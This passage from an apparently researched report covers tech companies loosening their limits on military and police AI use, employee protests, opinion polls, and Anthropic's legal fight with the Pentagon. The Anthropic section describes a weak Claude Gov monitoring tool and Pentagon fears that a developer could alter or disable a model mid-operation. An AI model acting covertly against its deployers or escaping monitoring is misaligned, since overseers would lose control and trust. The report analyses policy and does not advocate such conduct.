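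The dozen resignations at Google mattered more as a warning about recruitment than as a threat to staffing the project. Several rich companies were then competing for a small number of machine-learning researchers. Gizmodo had already revealed the contract in March, and the letter drew more attention to it. To keep the contract, Google would have had to defend it to customers, journalists and job applicants.

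Even then, staff protests at other companies failed, and the Maven protest is famous partly because it succeeded. In February 2019 at least 50 Microsoft employees demanded that the company cancel a contract, worth about $480 million, to supply headsets to the US Army. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, refused and said that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected. Amazon had also rejected its employees' demands over Rekognition.

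### The response to the military changes

Staff did not revolt on the scale of the Project Maven protests when OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024, or when Meta made an exemption to its own ban that November. Google faced more opposition, mostly before it changed its principles. In April 2024, employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, the Israeli cloud contract. Google dismissed 28 people within days and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all.

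The next month, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI research division, signed a letter asking it to end its work with armed forces. Perrigo reported in Time that August that the signatories were about 5 per cent of the division and had received no meaningful response. A similar share of Google's workforce had signed the Maven letter, but that was twenty times as many people. Google deleted its weapons and surveillance pledges nine months after the DeepMind letter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join a union, partly because of the deletion, but Google did not restore the pledges.

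OpenAI faced a much louder reaction when it made an agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026, while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for keeping its limits. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting those limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware, resigned over the agreement. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295 per cent in a day. OpenAI revised the agreement within days but did not abandon it.

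The uninstalls matter because they came from customers, who had played little part in the earlier campaigns. But a one-day percentage rise is hard to interpret without the number of users, and people who delete an app can reinstall it the next week. The backlash led OpenAI to change some wording, but apparently didn't threaten the company enough to make it give up its military customer.

| Campaign | Size | What the company did |
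|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures; about a dozen resignations | Did not renew the contract |
| Amazon, Rekognition, 2018–19 | Hundreds of employees | Kept selling to police until June 2020 |
| Microsoft, army headsets, 2019 | At least 50 employees | Kept the contract |
| Google, Project Nimbus, 2024 | About 50 dismissals, by the organisers' count | Kept the contract |
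| Google DeepMind, military work, 2024 | Nearly 200 signatures | Kept the work; later deleted its pledges |
| OpenAI, Pentagon agreement, 2026 | Dozens of its own employees on an open letter; at least one resignation | Revised the agreement |

### What the wider public thought

Police facial recognition was not especially unpopular. In a June 2019 Pew Research Center survey of 4,272 American adults, 56 per cent trusted law enforcement at least somewhat to use facial recognition responsibly, compared with 36 per cent for technology companies. Fifty-nine per cent thought it acceptable for law enforcement to use the technology to assess security threats in public spaces.

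In November 2021, after the protests and both moratoria, Pew asked 10,260 adults a different question: whether widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good or bad idea for society. Forty-six per cent said it would be a good idea, 27 per cent said a bad idea, and the rest were unsure. The two surveys show that Amazon and Microsoft were withholding something that more people favoured than opposed. They don't show that support fell, because trusting the police with a tool is different from wanting them to use it widely.

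Military AI had less support around the time Google adopted its principles. In August 2018, West, at the Brookings Institution, asked about 2,000 adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes, 39 per cent said no and 32 per cent did not know. When they were asked to suppose that adversaries were already doing so, support rose to 45 per cent and opposition fell to 25 per cent.

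Companies were more likely to keep their limits on police use than those on military use, roughly the reverse of what they would have done if they had followed majority opinion. Organised pressure therefore seems to have mattered more than general opinion, since a few thousand people who sign letters and call journalists can cause more trouble than millions who mildly approve of a product. However, the Brookings survey is too old to describe opinion in 2024, and its second question shows how easily mentioning rivals could change the answer.

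### Weaker workers or less visible uses

One explanation for Google's change is that its workers lost bargaining power. After Google's parent announced 12,000 job cuts in January 2023, threatening to resign became riskier for employees and put less pressure on managers. The 2024 dismissals over Nimbus would have reinforced this by giving DeepMind researchers good reason to hesitate before signing anything.

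The dismissals are weaker evidence that staff had lost influence than they look. Google dismissed people who had occupied offices or, it said, had taken part in the disruption, whereas the Maven campaign relied mainly on a letter and internal argument. AI researchers, whose departure would hurt Google most, were in even greater demand in 2024 than in 2018, so if they had lost influence, it was not because Google could easily replace them.

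The other explanation is that military uses had become harder to see and to blame on one company. Maven was a named project with a contract, a purpose and engineers who had been asked to work on it. When OpenAI deleted the military ban from its policy in 2024, no particular use was immediately apparent, which made a walkout hard to organise. Meta's employees did not have to build anything for the Pentagon, because contractors could download Llama and adapt it themselves.

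Microsoft's Israeli case supports this second explanation, because a visible use could force a response even from a company that was dismissing its critics. In August 2025, Microsoft dismissed four employees after protests that included a sit-in at Brad Smith's office. The following month, it disabled some of the services it provided to Israel's defence ministry. The protesters had little job security, but the Guardian had reported that a specific military unit was storing specific material on Microsoft's computers. Microsoft said it acted on evidence from its own review, which it had opened after that reporting.

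Reputational exposure explains the police moratoria better than it explains the military reversals. OpenAI's 2026 military agreement was very public, and the company kept it. Google also signed another Pentagon deal despite open staff opposition. The most plausible reading is that exposure can still lead to changes in a particular contract, but that by 2024 the companies wanted military business enough to accept more exposure.

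### Wrongful arrests

Amazon would face a continuing risk if it resumed selling facial recognition to police. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology by March 2026, mostly of Black people. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police detained her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the surveillance footage was not pregnant. Police jailed a Tennessee grandmother for nearly six months over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and she lost her home. Christopher Gatlin's lawsuit has already brought Amazon's name into one such case.

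These stories probably did not cause the moratoria. Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first American case to become widely known, and that happened in late June 2020, about two weeks after Amazon announced its moratorium. He later said, "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car." His case and those that followed are more likely to explain why Amazon extended its moratorium in 2021 and has kept it since, though Amazon gave no reason for the extension.

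The nine known wrongful arrests do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many others across the country have gone unreported. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of facial recognition in the first five years they used it. Officers also caused much of the harm themselves, by searching with poor photographs or prompting witnesses. But whatever the error rate, one identifiable person, a mistaken match and a company's name on the software are enough for a news story and a lawsuit that could damage the supplier's reputation. Amazon would be accepting that risk for customers who may pay only a few dollars a month.

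## The national-security reasons companies gave

By February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google had all loosened their military restrictions and were arguing that the United States or its fellow democracies had to lead in artificial intelligence. None of them said they had made the change for money or because their employees had stopped objecting. OpenAI, which changed its rules first, had initially given a much more modest explanation.

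### OpenAI: from clarity to democratic leadership

In January 2024 OpenAI said that it had rewritten its usage policy to make it clearer. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, told The Intercept that the company wanted principles that were easy to remember because ordinary users worldwide could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. A fuller statement, in Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* (2024), added that OpenAI was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on, and that it was "not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, said in an interview at Davos that the company had had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military".

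None of these statements mentioned China or any other rival. OpenAI (2024) made the argument about rivals nine months later, on 24 October 2024, the day the White House published a national security memorandum on AI. It wrote that democracies should "continue to take the lead in AI development" and suggested that its models could help the United States and its allies with logistics, translation and reducing civilian harm. Six weeks later it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril. In Anduril's (2024) announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal would help protect American military personnel.

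### Meta and the Chinese use of Llama

Meta gave its national-security reasons three days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted its Llama model for military use. In *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, published on 1 November 2024, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported that six researchers had built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, from an early version of Llama. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers had trained the model further on 100,000 military dialogue records to process intelligence and answer commanders' questions, and they hoped to use it later for strategic planning and command decisions.

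They claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not explain how they measured performance or say whether anyone was using the system. Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of text fragments used to train large models. Her comparison was a little unfair, because adapting a finished model takes far less data than training one from scratch. Reuters also found a paper from a state aircraft maker on using Llama 2 to train electronic-warfare strategies, and another on using Llama to help Chinese police process data.

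Meta replied that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its policy. But anyone who has downloaded a model can modify it without asking Meta, and RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that this makes the military ban hard to enforce. The ban therefore mainly restrained armed forces that respect licences, such as the US military, and evidently did not deter the ChatBIT team.

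This would have been a good argument for the exemption Meta announced on 4 November, but Clegg did not mention ChatBIT. He argued that the world would settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not", and that an American standard would be safer than a Chinese one. He left the countries using Llama for national security responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully.

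Politicians had drawn the opposite lesson from the Reuters story. According to CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called for the ENFORCE Act, a bill that could have effectively stopped American companies from releasing models like Llama. Meyer (2024), in *Meta’s military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*, read Meta's announcement partly as a defence of open release. Meta had already argued for open models months earlier, in a submission to the US government that cited federal agencies building tools on Llama 2 (Meta, 2024).

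Open release also limits Clegg's argument. If China's army can download the same model, letting the Pentagon use it removes a disadvantage but does not create a lead. Meta, and perhaps the United States, could still gain from making Llama the standard, but that is an argument about industrial influence more than military advantage. The argument remains popular with the industry, and an open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in August 2026 again presented open models as a way to extend American technological leadership.

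### Google's post

Google explained its new principles in a post by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as mobile phones, that governments and international bodies had since published their own frameworks, and that there was now a "global competition" for leadership in AI. Google said democracies should lead in AI, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". OpenAI's October statement used almost the same sentence, with "fairness" in place of "equality". By then this was probably stock industry language, so it is poor evidence of how Google's executives reached their decision.

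The post does not use the words "weapons" or "surveillance", so readers could not learn from it which promises Google had just dropped. The point about frameworks comes closest to a reason for dropping them, since a company may need fewer rules of its own once governments have written some. However, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) noted that the European Union's AI Act, the best-known of the new laws, excludes military uses. Google's pledge on weapons had covered some of those uses.

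### Testing the argument

Taken together, the companies' statements make an argument in four steps:

1. Rivals will use AI for military purposes.
2. Democracies need the best AI systems to defend themselves.
3. Private companies hold those systems.
4. A company that refuses to supply them therefore weakens democracies.

OpenAI published the fullest version of the national-security argument in its National Security Principles of July 2026, warning that the balance of power could shift if authoritarian states had advanced AI and the United States and its allies did not.

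The companies' claims about rivals' intentions are the easiest to support. The ChatBIT paper shows that Chinese military researchers wanted to use language models, regardless of how well ChatBIT worked. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that China has already closely integrated its AI companies with the PLA.

It is less clear whether democracies need the best systems. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) warns that technological supremacy may not improve security if it pushes armies to adopt unreliable systems too early. In November 2023, two months before OpenAI changed its policy, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that most systems on offer were not "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Models have improved greatly since then, so her remark is better evidence about OpenAI's decision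 than about decisions companies make now.

Technological leads may also be short-lived. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and concludes that giving up safeguards for a temporary lead makes no sense. The paper is about governments that cut regulation, so its argument applies only indirectly to suppliers. A small gap can also support the opposite conclusion, because a country that pauses could soon fall behind.

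Private companies do hold the strongest AI systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes American companies as having the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. But several companies have such systems, which weakens the last step of the argument. When Google left Project Maven, other contractors carried on with the work. The Pentagon loses rather little if one company refuses while its competitors sell, because it can change supplier, but it would be in real difficulty if all of them refused. The argument therefore supports the claim that an industry-wide boycott would be dangerous much better than the claim that Google in particular had to drop its pledges.

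There is also little sign that reluctant suppliers held the Pentagon back. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* says that the United States has little ability to use the most powerful models for many important defence needs, and attributes this mostly to a shortage of computing infrastructure and to slow policy and procurement. The paper calls for closer partnerships with AI companies, so it would probably have mentioned supplier restrictions if they were the main obstacle.

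If all four steps are sound, some companies should supply democratic governments with some kinds of AI, but it does not follow that they should drop every limit. A supplier can summarise an army's maintenance manuals and defend its networks while still refusing to help build weapons. OpenAI's own principles leave room for offensive military operations and do not rule out work on targeting, but they still exclude mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight.

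Google's deletion of its surveillance pledge is especially hard to justify on national-security grounds. The pledge ruled out only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The supposed reason for wanting democracies to lead is that they respect human rights, and a democracy that does would have lost nothing under the pledge.

The argument is also about who uses AI, so Meta's exemption for named governments fits it better than the deletions by OpenAI and Google. Deleting a rule for all customers does nothing to favour democracies. OpenAI has since said that it will give priority to partners who share its values. But in its 2026 principles, it acknowledges that some important American partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework", and allows strategic alignment to count in their favour.

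### Who should set the limits

Human-rights groups objected most strongly to Google's change. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) predicted a race to the bottom and warned that AI makes it harder to establish who is accountable for battlefield decisions. It conceded that nobody knew how closely Google had followed its old principles, but pointed out that employees had at least been able to cite them when objecting to a project. Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) warned that Google could now sell software that speeds up target selection, and urged the company to restore the ban.

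The scholars at NYU Stern were more sympathetic. They understood why Google wanted to stay competitive but thought it owed the public a justification and a detailed account of its new safeguards. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) raises a different problem, that an ally may misuse what it receives. The paper describes Israel's conduct in Gaza as genocide and asks whether the United States is complicit because Israel's military has American-made AI. Even if one disputes that description, selling only to friendly governments does not ensure that they will use the product lawfully.

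OpenAI's main reply is that these decisions belong to accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors". Its *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that businesses should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, made a similar argument to CNN about access to the company's cybersecurity tools.

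Some critics of the industry agree about who should decide. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that the document in which Anthropic sets out its model's values cannot replace democratic governance, and that military use should be settled by legislatures, treaties and the public. It also credits Anthropic with resisting the government more forcefully than any other major AI company had. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty and Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, all called for binding law.

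Nearly everyone in this dispute says they want legislation, but they disagree about what a company should do until it exists. In 2020, Microsoft chose to withhold facial recognition from police until Congress acted, which meant police would go without it if Congress did nothing. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, but supplies the Pentagon in the meantime under limits in its contract. It accepts that legal frameworks may sometimes have to change before a system is ready to use, though it makes that judgement case by case.

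The appeal to democratic oversight is less reassuring because the overseers aren't ready. In a later statement, OpenAI itself wrote that traditional oversight becomes "nearly impossible" when small teams with paper-era methods have to review systems running at machine speed. A supplier also doesn't overrule an elected government by declining a sale, since the government can buy from a competitor or ask the legislature for new powers. The complaint about unelected companies is strong only when so few of them have the technology that their refusals amount to public policy.

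### What the dates can show

If the companies' national-security reasons were sincere, their decisions should have followed some change in foreign threats. The table shows which of several events came early enough to have influenced each decision.

| Event | OpenAI's deletion, 10 January 2024 | Meta's exemption, 4 November 2024 | Google's deletion, 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
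| OpenAI's deletion, 10 January 2024 | – | Possible | Possible |
| White House memorandum on AI, 24 October 2024 | Too late | Possible | Possible |
| Reuters report on ChatBIT, 1 November 2024 | Too late | Possible, for the timing | Possible |
| Donald Trump's election victory, 5 November 2024 | Too late | Too late | Possible |
| Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, 7 November 2024, and OpenAI's with Anduril, 4 December 2024 | Too late | Too late | Possible |

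The war in Ukraine is a weak explanation for any of these decisions, although it came before all of them. OpenAI's decision came almost two years after the invasion and Google's almost three, and the three companies' statements arguing for democratic or American leadership do not mention the war. The war may have had a slower effect, by making military technology respectable again. BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* cites experts who say AI-assisted weapons have been used in Ukraine.

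ChatBIT also cannot have prompted OpenAI's deletion, because the Chinese paper appeared in June 2024, after the deletion. It probably did not prompt Meta's exemption either. Clegg's announcement named fourteen partner companies and described work that several of them had already done, which Meta could hardly have arranged in the weekend between the Reuters story and the announcement. The story may have affected when and how Meta presented the exemption.

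OpenAI was seeking military business before it published its case for democratic leadership. It was already working with DARPA when it changed the policy, and *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described its sales effort a week before the case appeared. OpenAI has since used the same language to sell abroad. Its document on its programme for foreign governments lists promoting "U.S.-built democratic AI" among its guiding principles. This doesn't prove that Altman and his colleagues were insincere, since people often believe arguments that are good for their business.

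Google's timing is the least informative of the three because it fits every explanation. Tiku and De Vynck (2025) report in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* that the company's pledges were still online on 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office. Fortune noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended the inauguration. The change looks like an adjustment to the new president, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had also alarmed the American industry that January with a cheap and capable model, and Google's rivals had announced defence work throughout the previous autumn. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) dates the Anthropic and Palantir deal to three days after Meta's exemption. Any of these could have persuaded Google that its pledges had become a disadvantage.

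The election is a poor explanation for the trend as a whole. OpenAI and Meta acted while Joe Biden was president, and OpenAI issued its October statement in support of his administration's memorandum.

### Why the argument did not reach the police

Amazon and Microsoft had been making a national-security case for years before they restricted sales to the police. In October 2018, a week after Google dropped out of the bidding for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, Jeff Bezos said that the country would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, GeekWire reported. Amazon was still bidding for the contract (Vanian, 2018, *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*). Bezos made the case again in December 2019, six months before the police moratorium. Engadget's *Jeff Bezos* (2019) reported that he called Americans "the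 good guys" and warned that the country had to keep its advantage in areas such as space, where China seemed to be catching up.

Later in October 2018, while Microsoft too was bidding for JEDI, Brad Smith argued in the company's *Technology and the US military* (2018) that the people who defend the country deserve its best technology, that civilian authorities control the armed forces, and that a company that withdraws from the market loses its say over how governments use AI. That December he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*. The same month he published a post titled "Facial recognition: It's time for action".

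The police moratorium did not change this. Eight months after it began, Smith told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that defence institutions would have to become world class at adopting digital technology. When the Pentagon cancelled Microsoft's JEDI contract that July, Microsoft (2021) published a post about its "steadfast" commitment to the department.

Smith's 2018 argument for selling to the military did not mention a foreign rival, and almost all of it also applies to the police. Officers protect the public, they usually answer to elected officials, and Microsoft could have kept its influence over police practice by staying in the market. Yet in 2020 he decided that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to the police until a law governed its use. Respect for democratic institutions therefore cannot explain why Microsoft treated the police and the military differently.

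Foreign competition is a better explanation, at least for Amazon. American police do not compete with Chinese police, and a slower burglary investigation would not put the country at risk of conquest. When Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used Llama for policing as well as military intelligence, Clegg replied by discussing national security and public services, and did not claim that American police had to catch up. In debates about policing, people mostly cite China as a warning. The NYU Stern scholars cited its use of facial recognition against Uyghur Muslims in Xinjiang as an example of what Google should avoid supporting.

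Amazon and Microsoft also had little need to use the national-security argument against their own moratoria, because it best suits sales to armed forces and federal agencies, which the moratoria largely did not cover. Under their existing policies, both companies could tell the Pentagon that they fully supported it and tell civil-rights groups that they had stopped selling facial recognition to the police.

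That separation could weaken. OpenAI's 2026 principles cover law enforcement as well as national security, and in them the company says that hard choices about force and privacy belong to governments that are accountable to their publics and respect the rule of law. Amazon or Microsoft could use the same reasoning to resume sales to the police, without having to cite a foreign rival.

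## The Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

When the Pentagon began telling AI suppliers to drop their restrictions on military use, Anthropic kept two of its own, and the Pentagon tried to shut it out of the defence market. The dispute is the closest thing to a test of what a developer risks by keeping a limit that a very powerful customer wants removed.

### A willing supplier with two limits

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national-security customers. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Anthropic won one of the Pentagon's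 four AI awards that summer.

Anthropic's usage policy was looser for military customers than for commercial ones. Military customers could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, run offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence collection. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a human making the decision.

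Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Pentagon a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, an objection that could lapse as models improve. On mass surveillance, he objected that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For instance, a government might lawfully collect thousands of scattered records about someone, and a model could assemble them into a detailed account of that person's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, so Anthropic wanted a limit stricter than the law.

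Anthropic could do little to enforce either limit. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, it could not see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the tool could not block anything. Like Amazon with its police customers, Anthropic relied on the customer to follow the terms. But Anthropic also trains its models to decline some tasks, which they can do even when the company can't monitor them. This training later became central to the case that Anthropic lost.

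### The demand for any lawful use

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its prohibitions with wording that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December, Amodei exchanged draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

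On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request a purchasing rule. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he instructed officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

Hegseth's provision changes who sets the limits. Under Anthropic's policy, a legal use could still breach the contract, whereas the provision leaves the law as the only constraint on the customer. For classified work, the Pentagon's own lawyers will usually be the first people to decide what the law allows, and often the only ones.

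Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later described the meeting to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The second threat implied that the Pentagon could not do without a product that the first treated as too dangerous to use.

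Amodei replied publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

### The orders of February and March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred even a caterer at an army base from paying to use Claude.

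Agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons for the § 3252 designation in a four-page memorandum on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and said the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

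Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because § 4713 and § 3252 have different routes to judicial review. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under § 4713 can directly petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the § 3252 designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's posts, before Lin in San Francisco.

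### Lin's ruling

Lin suspended the orders challenged in her court on 26 March and ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims on 27 August. She found that officials had punished the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused § 3252.

On the free-speech claim, Lin had to decide whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without them. The two limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared Anthropic for secret work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after newspapers had reported the dispute, and they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael had listed Anthropic's dealings with the press as one reason its risk level rose.

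The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin didn't accept this, partly because Michael was still negotiating cordially while Trump and Hegseth were denouncing the company. If she was right, a supplier that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Because Anthropic both refused and argued its position publicly, its case alone is not enough to separate the effects of keeping a limit from the effects of publicly defending it.

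The § 3252 claim depended on the word "adversary". Congress defined a supply chain risk in that statute as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national-security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, such as malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its terms openly, and she found no basis for suspecting that it would go from bargaining to sabotage.

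The Pentagon also changed its account of the danger during the case. In a 17 March declaration, Michael said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. A week later he mentioned only the risk in new versions of the model, and by the summer the government's lawyers said that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Anthropic had given undisputed evidence that it had no such access. The Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it.

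Officials skipped steps that the statute and the Pentagon's own regulations required. They did not explain to Congress which milder measures they had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic learned the factual grounds for its designation only after it sued.

Anthropic lost on some points. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and ruled for several agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and buy from another supplier, as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do.

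### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had been less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

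On 25 September the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They used a broader definition than Lin's. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation. The supplier need not be an adversary. The majority also held that a person can manipulate something without meaning harm.

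Applying this definition, Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training it not to perform certain tasks. The Pentagon could reasonably fear, in his view, that future training would stop Claude from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed by contract. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the relevant question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

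Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition of a supply chain risk. This is almost certainly an error for "did not", since it would have put her on the majority's side of the main issue.

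The wording of the statutes explains why the two courts disagreed about whether Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the wording doesn't fully explain their other disagreements. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but the majority rejected that claim. Lin also thought the missing procedural steps might have changed Hegseth's mind, while the majority thought they would not have. Some of this may be because Lin was also reviewing Trump's and Hegseth's hostile posts. Even so, the courts took very different views of Hegseth's motives for two designations he made on the same day in the same dispute.

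The majority's reading could apply to most AI developers, not just Anthropic, because developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, which this reading treats as manipulating a product's design. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant risk before excluding a developer, but it would not have to show that the developer meant any harm.

### Where the orders stand

| Order | What it required | Result so far |
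|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | Federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin ruled it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | The government conceded that no statute authorised this; Lin ruled it unlawful |
| § 3252 designation, 3 March | Anthropic's exclusion from national-security systems | Lin ruled it unlawful |
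| § 4713 designation, 3 March | Claude's removal from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The § 4713 designation was still in force after Lin's ruling, though some commentators treated the ruling as the end of the matter. Lawyers writing on Mondaq told contractors that measures such as certifying that they did not use Claude were "no longer legally required". On 3 September the Pentagon reminded the appeals court that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Contractors may now use Claude for other customers but not for their Pentagon work.

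On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Its main reason, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, was that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. This is surprising because the same judges had found "novel and difficult questions" in the case in April, as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported.

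### The Pentagon's case

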